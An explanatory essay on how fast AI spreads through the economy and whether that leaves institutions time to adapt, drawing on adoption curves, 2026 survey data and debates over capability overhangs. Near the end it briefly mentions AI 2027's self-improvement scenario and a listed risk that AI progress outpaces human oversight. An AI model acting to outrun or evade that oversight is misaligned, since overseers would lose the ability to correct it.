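# How the Speed of AI Diffusion Affects Warning Time and Society's Ability to Adapt

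## What do diffusion, warning time and adaptation mean?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, workers and countries until it changes how work is done. In artificial intelligence (AI), diffusion can be much slower than technical progress. Developers can raise an AI system's capability, or what it can do when tested, within months, but a hospital or an insurance company may need years to reorganise its work around the same system. The length of this lag affects how much time governments, firms and workers have to prepare for AI's effects, and people who study AI disagree about whether a long lag helps. Historians and economists have studied similar lags since at least the 1930s, including those of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most sectors use and which lead to further inventions.

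### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The usual division of the process into invention, innovation and diffusion comes from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who proposed it in the 1930s. *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997), an essay on how fast new technologies spread, explains the three stages with nuclear power. Invention is the first demonstration that something can work, as when Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced a controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Innovation is the first practical use, which came sixteen years later, when a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial power. Diffusion is the spread that followed over the next forty years or so, until more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of US electricity.

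In everyday English, "innovation" covers all of this, which causes confusion. Schumpeter used the word only for the step from a working principle to a usable product. Most inventions never completed that step, and those that did usually took a long time. Grubler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which the typical gap between invention and innovation was fifteen to forty years.

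A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies the distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion to AI. Building a new large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is invention. Using the model to power a better legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Innovation now often follows invention very quickly, because a company can put a new model into an existing product overnight, but adoption by law firms takes longer.

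*AI as Normal Technology* divides diffusion further, into early use by individuals and later changes in organisations, laws and norms. The table follows the paper's scheme and gives an AI example and a type of measurement for each step.

| Stage | Step | Example in AI | What tracks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
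| Innovation | Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without the tool |
| Diffusion | Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Changes in organisations, laws and norms | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

The last column matters for anyone who wants a warning, because a benchmark score can jump in a week while economic indicators stay flat for years, even though both measurements are correct.

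### Why the stages move at different speeds

AI capability depends on research at a small number of companies, while adoption, the decision of one person or firm to use a technology, depends on everyone else. Comin and Mestieri (2014) describe diffusion as the cumulative result of these decisions over time, and note that most companies in most countries are far behind the technological frontier. These companies are mainly concerned with getting access to better technology that already exists, so a breakthrough at the frontier may not change their plans for the year.

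Adoption also has a depth, meaning how much of the work the technology does. According to figures Narayanan cites, about 40% of US adults were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Though now old, these figures still show that many people can use a technology for only a little of their work.

The lifespan of existing equipment can limit how fast physical technology spreads. Grubler finds that cars replaced horses on US roads in about twelve years, counting from 10% to 90% of the change, and that catalytic converters later spread through the US car fleet in the same time. This is probably because working horses and cars both last about ten to twelve years, and people replace them when they wear out. The limit mostly doesn't apply to AI software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario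 Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies can distribute AI software almost instantly over the internet, so historical lags may not carry over to AI.

The need for reorganisation can still slow the spread of software. Grubler ranks technical change by scope, from small improvements, through radical changes in single devices, to changes in whole systems along with the organisations and institutions around them. The wider the scope, the longer diffusion tends to take. An AI tool that checks spelling can be adopted without anyone's permission, while an AI system that handles insurance claims needs new procedures and job descriptions, and someone accountable for its mistakes.

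Hall (2004) argues in *Innovation and Diffusion* that a new technology's contribution to growth depends largely on how, and how fast, it spreads among its potential users. So a very capable technology can have a small economic effect for a long time if its adoption is shallow.

Some public disagreement about AI comes from mixing up the stages. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. One expert may predict artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030. Another may predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

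### Warning time and adaptation time

Warning time is the time between the first signal that decision-makers could recognise and the point at which the effect becomes large. It includes time when nobody pays attention to the signal, so a ministry that ignores a clear signal for five years still had five years of warning.

Adaptation means changes in laws, institutions, skills and habits that reduce a technology's harm or help people gain from it. Adaptation time runs from the same first signal until those changes work. It includes the months or years that officials spend noticing the signal and arguing over whether it is real, as well as the time spent drafting a law, funding a training programme and waiting for the first trainees to finish.

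These definitions imply that society can prepare in time only if warning time is longer than adaptation time. Slow diffusion does not guarantee enough time, since twenty years of warning is too little for a response that takes thirty. Two years is plenty for a rule that a regulator can issue in six months.

Adaptation spreads gradually too, and sometimes more slowly than technology. Grubler dates the first US state law on compulsory schooling to 1847 and the last to 1927, eighty years later. Postage stamps took close to fifty years to spread from England to the rest of a sample of 37 countries. Neither case involved an emergency, so these figures probably overstate how long legislators need under pressure. Popular reaction can be much quicker, though breaking a machine is easier than writing a labour law. In 1830 English farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots,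 and Grubler's fitted curve puts the spread of those attacks, from 10% to 90% of the total, at thirteen days.

Each effect of AI also has its own warning time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it. Labour and education policy can wait until economic effects appear, which allows more time to observe and adjust.

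### The adoption curve

Technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. Plotted over time, the share of users forms an S. The simplest formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

A(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The midpoint, t0, is the date when adoption reaches 50%. The speed of diffusion is k, and a larger k makes the curve steeper. The constant e is about 2.718. Grubler fits a version of this curve to the growth of the US canal network and gets a midpoint of 1835 and a duration, from 10% to 90%, of 31 years. Cistercian monasteries initially spread across medieval Europe at about the same rate.

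Rearranging the formula gives the time at which adoption reaches any given share:

t - t0 = (1/k) × ln(A/(1 - A))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Adoption reaches 10% at 2.20/k years before the midpoint and 90% at 2.20/k years after it, so the whole climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k years. Adoption reaches 5% at 2.94/k years before the midpoint. Dividing 2.94 by 4.39 gives a handy rule: the time from 5% to 50% is about two-thirds of the time from 10% to 90%, whatever the speed.

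Suppose that decision-makers notice a technology when 5% of its eventual users have it, and that its effects become large at 50%. If adoption takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, k is about 0.15 and they notice the technology about 20 years before the midpoint. If adoption takes 6 years, k is about 0.73 and they notice it about 4 years before. A reform that takes 12 years to work after they notice the technology would be in time in the first case and about 8 years late in the second. It would be just in time if adoption took about 18 years to go from 10% to 90%.

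Better monitoring adds warning time, but less when adoption is fast. Catching the signal at 1% adoption instead of 5% adds about 11 years of warning on the 30-year curve but only a little over 2 years on the 6-year curve. Getting 12 years of warning on the 6-year curve would require recognising the signal when only about one in 6,500 eventual users had adopted the technology. At that point, it would be very hard to distinguish from the many technologies that never spread widely.

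This is all an illustration, and the 5% and 50% thresholds are arbitrary. The working paper *Interpreting Diffusion Curves In Sociotechnical Transitions* (2026) treats diffusion curves as patterns in data and rejects the idea that they are causes or universal laws. Three of the simplifications seem to matter most for AI.

The formula assumes a steady pace because k is constant, but real adoption can speed up when a product changes. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that Narayanan writes with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on a given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. If adoption follows the 30-year curve for five years after the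 5% signal and then speeds up to the pace of the 6-year curve, it will be at about 10% when the pace changes and reach the midpoint only 3 years later. Planners who expected 20 years of warning would get 8, and 5 of those would have passed before the pace changed. A slowdown would give them extra time.

Nobody knows the ceiling in advance, either. The curve shows adoption as a share of eventual users, but an observer in the early years can count only current users. If 5% of all firms have adopted and only 40% ever will, adoption is already at an eighth of its final level. On the 30-year curve, the midpoint is then about 13 years away, rather than the 20 it would be if every firm eventually adopted. At that midpoint, a fifth of all firms would be using the technology, rather than half.

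The estimated time to the midpoint also depends on what is counted. On the 30-year curve, the US figures from August 2024 would put the midpoint less than 3 years away based on the share of adults using AI (40%), but about 27 years away based on the share of work hours (around 2%). Work hours are probably more informative about the effect on jobs, and they fit the idea of depth of adoption better, but a survey of users is much easier to run and its results usually come first.

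### Two views of the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects on the world will be gradual even if capability advances quickly, and that the delay gives institutions time to adapt. The opposing view is that the delay hides progress while a gap grows between what existing AI could do in the economy and what people use it for (a "capability overhang"), until the effects arrive together and with little warning. Narayanan discusses these positions with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation from April 2025. Cotra worries that AI companies will apply their systems mainly to further AI research, so that people outside feel the change suddenly.

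## Why might slow diffusion give institutions time?

Slow diffusion might give institutions time because a new capability must pass through a series of steps before it affects the world, and each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to intervene. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe these steps as a long causal chain, in which AI does good or harm only when people deploy it. They therefore think institutions should worry less about how fast developers improve AI and work harder on how people use it. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

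### Speed limits and points of leverage

Something different slows each stage. The speed of invention depends partly on how much an AI system can learn without real-world use. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post commenting on the argument, contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess in three hours, with self-driving cars, which have been in development for more than two decades. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many kinds of work to be more like driving. Firms treat much of what they know as trade secrets or never write it down, and finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works usually means trying it on people, which societies restrict.

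Innovation takes time because a model that scores well on tests isn't necessarily a reliable product. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the practical skills of a working lawyer. Users then have to learn what a product is good for, which they tend to do slowly but predictably. Changes to organisations and laws are much harder to predict because they usually need many people to agree.

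Safety-critical uses, where a mistake can injure or kill someone, spread slowest, partly because testers can't foresee every situation a complex system will meet. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from Epic, a medical-records company, that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

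Doctors' use of AI mostly fits this pattern. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors were using AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are old. Brown's *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (2026) reports that Erik Wexler, who runs the US health system Providence, told a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 that AI transcription of appointments was saving some physicians two to four hours a day. That is a big saving, but it is in paperwork, where a doctor can easily correct a mistake.

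The steps that slow the spread of AI also give people chances to intervene. For example, the developer of an AI system that diagnoses skin cancer could hold it back until it is reliable, and a medical regulator could restrict its sale. A hospital could require a doctor to confirm each diagnosis, and malpractice law would give the doctor a reason to check properly. If the system missed cancers in older patients, any of these people could respond before most hospitals had it.

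Slow diffusion helps much less against someone who wants to cause harm, since a criminal doesn't need approval from an institution such as a hospital to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They base their argument about jobs on the speed of diffusion and their argument about misuse on resilience, meaning defences spread across society.

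### What if AI improves itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed limits would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. An AI system that redesigned its own software would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. They therefore barely discuss self-improvement, which surprised the writer Scott Alexander, who sees it as one of the main points in dispute. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

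The argument seems strong for some limits and weak for others. Better AI can't make a five-year trial take less than five years. But unreliability also slows adoption, and technical progress can remove it. Technical progress can also remove, at least in part, the need to reorganise work around a tool. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that a flexible enough AI system could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure the job. It also suggests that startups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI quickly and outcompete more cautious competitors, much as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

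Legal limits on AI would stay in force even if AI could improve itself, but a country gives up more by restricting a better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and the prescription matters most for these limits. They want governments and firms to keep people in control of AI systems, and they expect market forces to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. That incentive weakens as errors become rarer.

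### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he is optimistic about the technology but expects the rest of the economy to slow it down.

Part of the argument is the "cost disease" that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described. When some sectors become more productive, their products get cheaper, and the sectors that haven't improved make up a growing share of the economy. Much of US output already comes from slow-moving sectors that governments run or subsidise, and Cowen doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. This effect grows as AI improves, so AI's success in software would leave the economy more dependent on hospitals and schools.

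Bottlenecks add to the delay. If AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the speed of regulatory approval becomes the constraint. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 20 for research and 80 for trials and approval. Making the research ten times faster shortens the project to 82 weeks, and even instant research would shorten it only to 80.

Cowen's most extreme version of the point uses the O-ring model, in which the weakest part of a process sets the quality of the whole. If a job has five steps that must all go right, and AI does four perfectly while a person gets the fifth right 90% of the time, the job succeeds 90% of the time, however much better the AI becomes. The argument has an obvious gap, since a firm could give the fifth step to AI as well. Cowen limits the claim to work in which AI has to collaborate with people, so how widely it applies depends on how much work continues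 to require that collaboration.

Another argument is that US economic growth has stayed close to 2% a year through enormous technological change, though Cowen admits to having no satisfactory model of why. Cowen's explicit guess is that AI will add half a percentage point a year. An economy growing at 2.5% would be about 16% larger after thirty years than one growing at 2%, but most people would hardly notice the difference in any single year.

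But an economy can grow slowly, at 2.5%, while one occupation loses half its jobs. Cowen's argument is therefore more useful for predicting the size of the economy than for predicting how much warning a particular group of workers would get.

### How much work does AI do?

Surveys from 2026 broadly support the idea that many people use AI for a small part of their work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which of their main tasks they did with generative AI. In May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs. The share was 33% in the third quarter of 2024, according to the same survey's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming).

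The share of work hours that involve AI is much smaller. It was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey. Adoption by firms looks slower still. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in a US Census Bureau survey used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025.

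| What the survey counts (US) | Share | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that use AI in at least one function | 18% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39% | Q2 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which it helped | 6.3% | Q2 2026 | FRED Blog |
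| Work hours that it saved | 2.2% | Q2 2026 | FRED Blog |

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on what they count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025 that gave 18% for firms, 41% for workers and 78% when researchers asked senior leaders of firms. The 18% figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally. Weighted by employment, it rises to 32%, and among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% use AI. Workers can also use AI when their employer hasn't adopted it.

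As with the 2024 figures, the estimated time left depends on the measure. If AI use keeps following a logistic curve at its recent pace, the share of workers who use AI would pass 50% within a year. The share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little over a year and a half, and on the same kind of curve it would reach 50% in nine or ten years. If AI only ever helps with half of all work hours, the midpoint of its spread would be 25% of hours, perhaps six or seven years away. These are rough extrapolations from a short series of self-reported data, and faster growth would shorten all of these times.

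Bick and colleagues find that weekly hours of AI use per work user have been flat so far, and most of the growth in assisted hours seems to come from new users. The FRED Blog instead interprets the data as showing that existing users rely on AI more heavily. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but the highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

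Results from Bick and colleagues also give some direct support to the idea of speed limits. Several AI exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. If capability alone determined use, these scores would predict adoption well, but they explain only 5% to 53% of the variation across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, which Bick and colleagues suggest may reflect privacy rules and limited technical skills. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use it. Adoption is also very low in patient care, but much of that work is physical, so the data can't show how much of this is due to caution about safety.

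Firms that use AI also tend to use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. A column on the survey from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, gives the sample as 734 senior financial executives, mostly chief financial officers. The executives believed that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. They expected little net change in employment soon, with larger cuts at larger firms and a shift away from routine clerical work.

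Economists gave a similar account to Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chairman, at the Fed's conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), they described AI use as "wide but shallow" and said that firms set the pace. They also warned that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock", like the loss of US factory jobs when imports from China surged in the 2000s. That shock was small relative to the whole US economy but devastating for some towns, so averages can hide severe local harm.

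The World Bank's *Making AI work* explains why the speed of AI's economic effects might depend on firms. More than three billion people use generative AI every month, but the effect on total jobs and growth has been limited because firms have to redesign their work first. Productivity may even fall while they pay for the reorganisation and rise afterwards, a pattern economists call the J-curve.

### Has AI spread faster than electricity or the PC?

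The main objection is that AI is spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares its adoption with that of household technologies from electricity to the internet and concludes that AI has spread faster than most technologies in history. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer reached 20% within three years. If AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, past lags are a poor guide to how much time institutions will have.

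Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. A household that bought a PC in the early 1980s had spent a lot of money and presumably meant to use it, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. They think generative AI may well have spread much more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. They also discount a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, because it took roughly another year to reach 200 million and two months is too short for people to change how they work.

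In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion from deployment, the instant release of AI software. They acknowledge that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. It also makes diffusion feel much faster, because people have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear about it.

The survey data support this reply for now. AI assists about 6% of work hours, so it is hard to claim that it has already transformed most jobs. But the reply has two weaknesses. First, Narayanan and Kapoor say only that slower adoption than the PC is "quite possible", since the comparison they cite doesn't measure hours for both technologies. Second, wide, shallow use may be how deep use begins. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that workers who use it in one area tend to take it up in others. They suggest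 that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then find more uses for it. If so, the 45% of workers who already use AI have made most of that effort, and their use could deepen faster than it has so far.

New firms are another way around the speed limits, since they have no old procedures to reorganise. At the Fed conference, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, said that the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year. Brown reports that startups are more willing than established companies to let AI build products and fix bugs on its own. This evidence is only suggestive, because most new businesses stay small, but an established company that takes ten years to adapt may lose out sooner to a competitor that used AI from the start.

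### Do institutions use the time?

Even if diffusion takes decades, institutions benefit only if they use that time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or end up taking harsher measures that work less well. As an example of institutions failing to adapt, they note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of not modernising have become obvious.

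The example shows a problem with the whole argument. Institutions cause much of the delay in diffusion because they are slow to change their rules and procedures, but adapting to AI also requires them to make such changes. A university that takes ten years to decide how its staff may use AI gains ten years before AI changes its work, but it may well spend all of them on the decision. So we can't assume from long lags in the history of technology that governments will act energetically in the time a lag gives them. Cars and electricity are the obvious historical tests.

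Some delay does come from elsewhere. If firms are slow because their managers haven't worked out how to use AI, a government can prepare while they learn. The Fed has at least started preparing. It announced five task forces in June 2026, and according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), one of them is assessing the economic impact of new general-purpose technologies, including AI. In Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026), Warsh acknowledges that AI could cause widespread job losses or a stock market fall, and says that Fed staff have begun to evaluate different scenarios. He asked the task forces for recommendations by the end of the year but has warned that some may be late. The Fed is therefore still analyzing the issue more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Changing a school system is also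 far harder than changing interest rates.

Governments may also decide to shorten the delay. The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the Fed's task force on jobs and productivity, told the conference that sectors such as health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". He thinks these barriers would limit job losses but might also keep the economy stagnant. The World Bank advises governments to remove policies that stop firms from reorganising. Doing so may help growth, but it would also take away some of the time that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on. The World Bank also recommends support for retraining, which would have to come early enough to help.

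Shallow use makes that early investment hard to justify to voters. Bonney and colleagues found that only about 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI, so a legislator who proposes an expensive retraining programme today has few displaced workers to point to. Bonney and colleagues also found that employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into more of their business functions, but that is a correlation in a survey.

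## How could slow diffusion hide a coming shock?

A legislator who sees few displaced workers may conclude that AI can't do much of their work. But firms also use AI lightly because they haven't yet reorganised around it, even when it could do a great deal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and tells us little about the technology. Slow diffusion can therefore build up a capability overhang, a gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for. Adoption and its effects could then jump once the obstacles weaken.

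### A simple model of the overhang

One equation is enough to show the mechanism:

dA/dt = λ(C - A)

Here C is the share of work that AI could do, A is the share that it does, and dA/dt is the pace at which A rises. The overhang is the gap C - A, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which it closes. If λ is 5% a year, AI takes over about a twentieth of the remaining gap each year.

Suppose AI could do 60% of all work (C) and does 10% (A0), and adoption closes this gap at a rate λ. If λ is 5% a year, AI's share of work initially rises by 2.5 percentage points a year. If λ is 50%, it initially rises by 25 points a year, even though C is the same. If C and λ stay constant, AI's share after t years is A(t) = C - (C - A0)e^(-λt), and half the gap closes in 0.69/λ years.

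| Illustration: C = 60%, A starts at 10% | λ = 5% a year | λ = 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial pace (points a year) | 2.5 | 25 |
| AI's share of work after one year | 12% | 30% |
| AI's share of work after five years | 21% | 56% |
| Time to close half the gap | 14 years | 1.4 years |

These numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured C or λ for a whole economy.

An overhang is hard to detect by watching adoption. In another economy, AI might be able to do only 20% of the work, already do 10%, and close the gap at 25% a year. Its adoption would also start out rising by 2.5 points a year. After four years AI would be doing about 16% of the work there and 19% in the economy with the 60% ceiling, a difference that a survey might easily miss. But the economy with the 20% ceiling would have almost no shock left, while the other would face a very large one if λ rose.

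The US data have the same ambiguity. The share of work hours that involve AI has been rising by roughly 1.4 percentage points a year, which implies a λ of about 2.5% a year if C is 60%, or about 9% if C is 20%.

Estimates of C vary widely. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes two tests with results from March 2026. GDPval, a test by OpenAI, consists of tasks from 44 occupations that take professionals seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model as good as a professional's or better on 83% of a subset of 220 tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects that take people several days, and the best AI system completed about 4% of those to a human standard. Both figures are now old, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the length of task AI can handle has grown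 quickly since. Still, the gap between 83% and 4% suggests that AI which does well on separate tasks may not be able to do the job they belong to.

The equation also leaves out that firms learn from each other, so adoption is usually slow while there are few users to copy, as in the logistic curve. On a logistic curve with a 60% ceiling, starting at 10% and using the fast speed from the earlier example (k of 0.73), adoption would rise by about 6 points a year at first, rather than 25. A sudden jump therefore requires something that many firms respond to directly, without waiting to see how other firms do.

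### What could make many firms adopt at once?

The time people spend checking AI output could hide a coming shock. Tawil points out that even if a model works 99% of the time, people often still have to check all of its output. Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to draft a contract and 40 minutes to check an AI draft. If 99% of the AI's drafts are right and the lawyer checks them all and rewrites the bad ones, the average contract takes 40.6 minutes, which saves about a third of the time. If the firm becomes confident enough in the AI to check only one draft in ten, the average falls to about 4 minutes, though the AI may have improved very little in between. Most of the remaining errors would then reach clients, so a firm would do this only once errors had become rare or easy to fix. But many firms might make that decision after the same model release.

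Price can also hide a coming shock. A firm has little reason to use an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) while the agent costs more than an employee doing the same work, but a strong reason once it costs less. Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects agents to keep getting cheaper while wages can fall only so far. A price cut also reaches every customer on the same day.

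Agents could also reduce the need for reorganisation, which accounts for much of the expected delay. The people Tawil calls "the alarmed" imagine a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that uses the same email, files and software as an employee working from home. A firm that knows how to take on a contractor would already know roughly how to take on an agent. Those Tawil calls "the patient" reply that company data often sit in old and incompatible systems, agents create new security holes, and someone has to answer for their mistakes. I find it plausible that agents will require less reorganisation but still some, since even a human contractor needs access, instructions and a manager.

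New firms, which have nothing to reorganise, could also make the change abrupt for established ones. An insurer may barely use AI for years, lose customers to a cheaper new rival, and then cut staff in a hurry. Surveys of how established firms use AI would give little warning of this.

There is some evidence that paid use of AI is speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does. Revenue may also come from a small number of very heavy users.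 But it also reflects work that agents do unattended, which a survey of workers' hours probably misses.

### Recessions

A recession hits many firms at once and can make them carry out changes they had put off. Managers have good reasons not to disrupt a working office while orders are strong, but when orders fall, they have less output to lose and more pressure to cut costs.

Earlier automation in the United States seems to have spread steadily but reduced employment in a few sudden drops. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, studied routine occupations, such as clerical work and machine operation, in which people follow well-defined procedures. They found that essentially all the job losses in these occupations happened during economic downturns, although the technology that replaced the workers had been spreading the whole time.

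Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used online job advertisements to study employers' behaviour. After the recession of 2007–09, employers in the hardest-hit US cities raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and the difference lasted until at least 2015. Employers in those cities also invested more in technology. If the recession had only let employers be choosier while jobs were scarce, the higher requirements should have faded as the labour market recovered.

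The evidence from other countries is weaker. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries outside the United States. Employment didn't recover more slowly after the recent recessions than after earlier ones, and industries with more routine work did no worse than others. So the American pattern may depend on how easily US employers can dismiss people.

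For AI, the risk is that a recession arrives when the overhang is already large. In the illustration, an economy that spends five years at λ = 5% reaches an AI share of 21%, and its planners would expect to wait almost nine more years to reach 35%. If a recession then raised λ to 50%, reaching 35% would take less than a year. The rise might well be smaller, because recessions also make it harder for firms to borrow and invest. This probably hinders AI adoption less than it hindered the adoption of factory machinery, since firms can rent AI by the month.

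### Leicht's two phases of automation

Leicht describes another way slow change can mislead people. In many policy debates, people treat AI as either a normal automation technology or one that makes large amounts of human labour obsolete. Leicht thinks it will be the first and then the second.

In the normal phase, AI agents outperform people in some narrow areas, but people still have to manage them or do the parts of the job the agents can't. Some workers lose out, but overall employment holds up because cheaper services attract more demand, people spend more on work that still needs humans, and new occupations appear around the technology.

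The displacement phase begins when agents meet two conditions. First, they are autonomous enough that no human tasks remain in the areas where they work. For example, a software engineer who used to direct a team of agents is replaced by a firm made up of agents. Second, they are general enough that displaced workers run out of other areas to move into. People could still find work where their relative disadvantage is smallest, but their wages would have to compete with the falling cost of agents.

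Leicht guesses that the gap between the phases will be about five years, because it is hard to train AI in fuzzy domains and political backlash will slow adoption. The argument only requires the phases to be distinct. If they are, both optimists and pessimists should expect stable employment in the early years, so seeing it wouldn't show which side is right. Politicians may still trust whichever experts seem to have been right so far, which would leave the people who warned of mass displacement with the least credibility just as displacement began.

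This argument is weak because it is difficult to refute: someone who predicts normality followed by upheaval can treat every normal year as confirmation. Leicht seems aware of the problem and asks for indicators that sceptics could accept in advance, including more detailed official data on automation and rules requiring AI companies to disclose how customers use their models. A rising share of jobs done entirely by agents, with nobody managing them, would be a sign that the displacement phase was near.

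### Progress inside AI laboratories

The examples so far have held C fixed and let λ rise. C can also rise, and could do so quickly if AI speeds up AI research. That speedup would happen inside a few companies, while A depends on everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has long argued that economic growth may not speed up until after the decisive developments in AI. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, Google lists the related danger that AI progress could become too fast for human oversight and governance to respond.

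OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. Its post *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, said that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from 18 November, estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. The table gives those estimates and a measure from Anthropic, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

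| Company | What it measured | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that its Claude models led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The OpenAI and Anthropic measures aren't comparable. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and this measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

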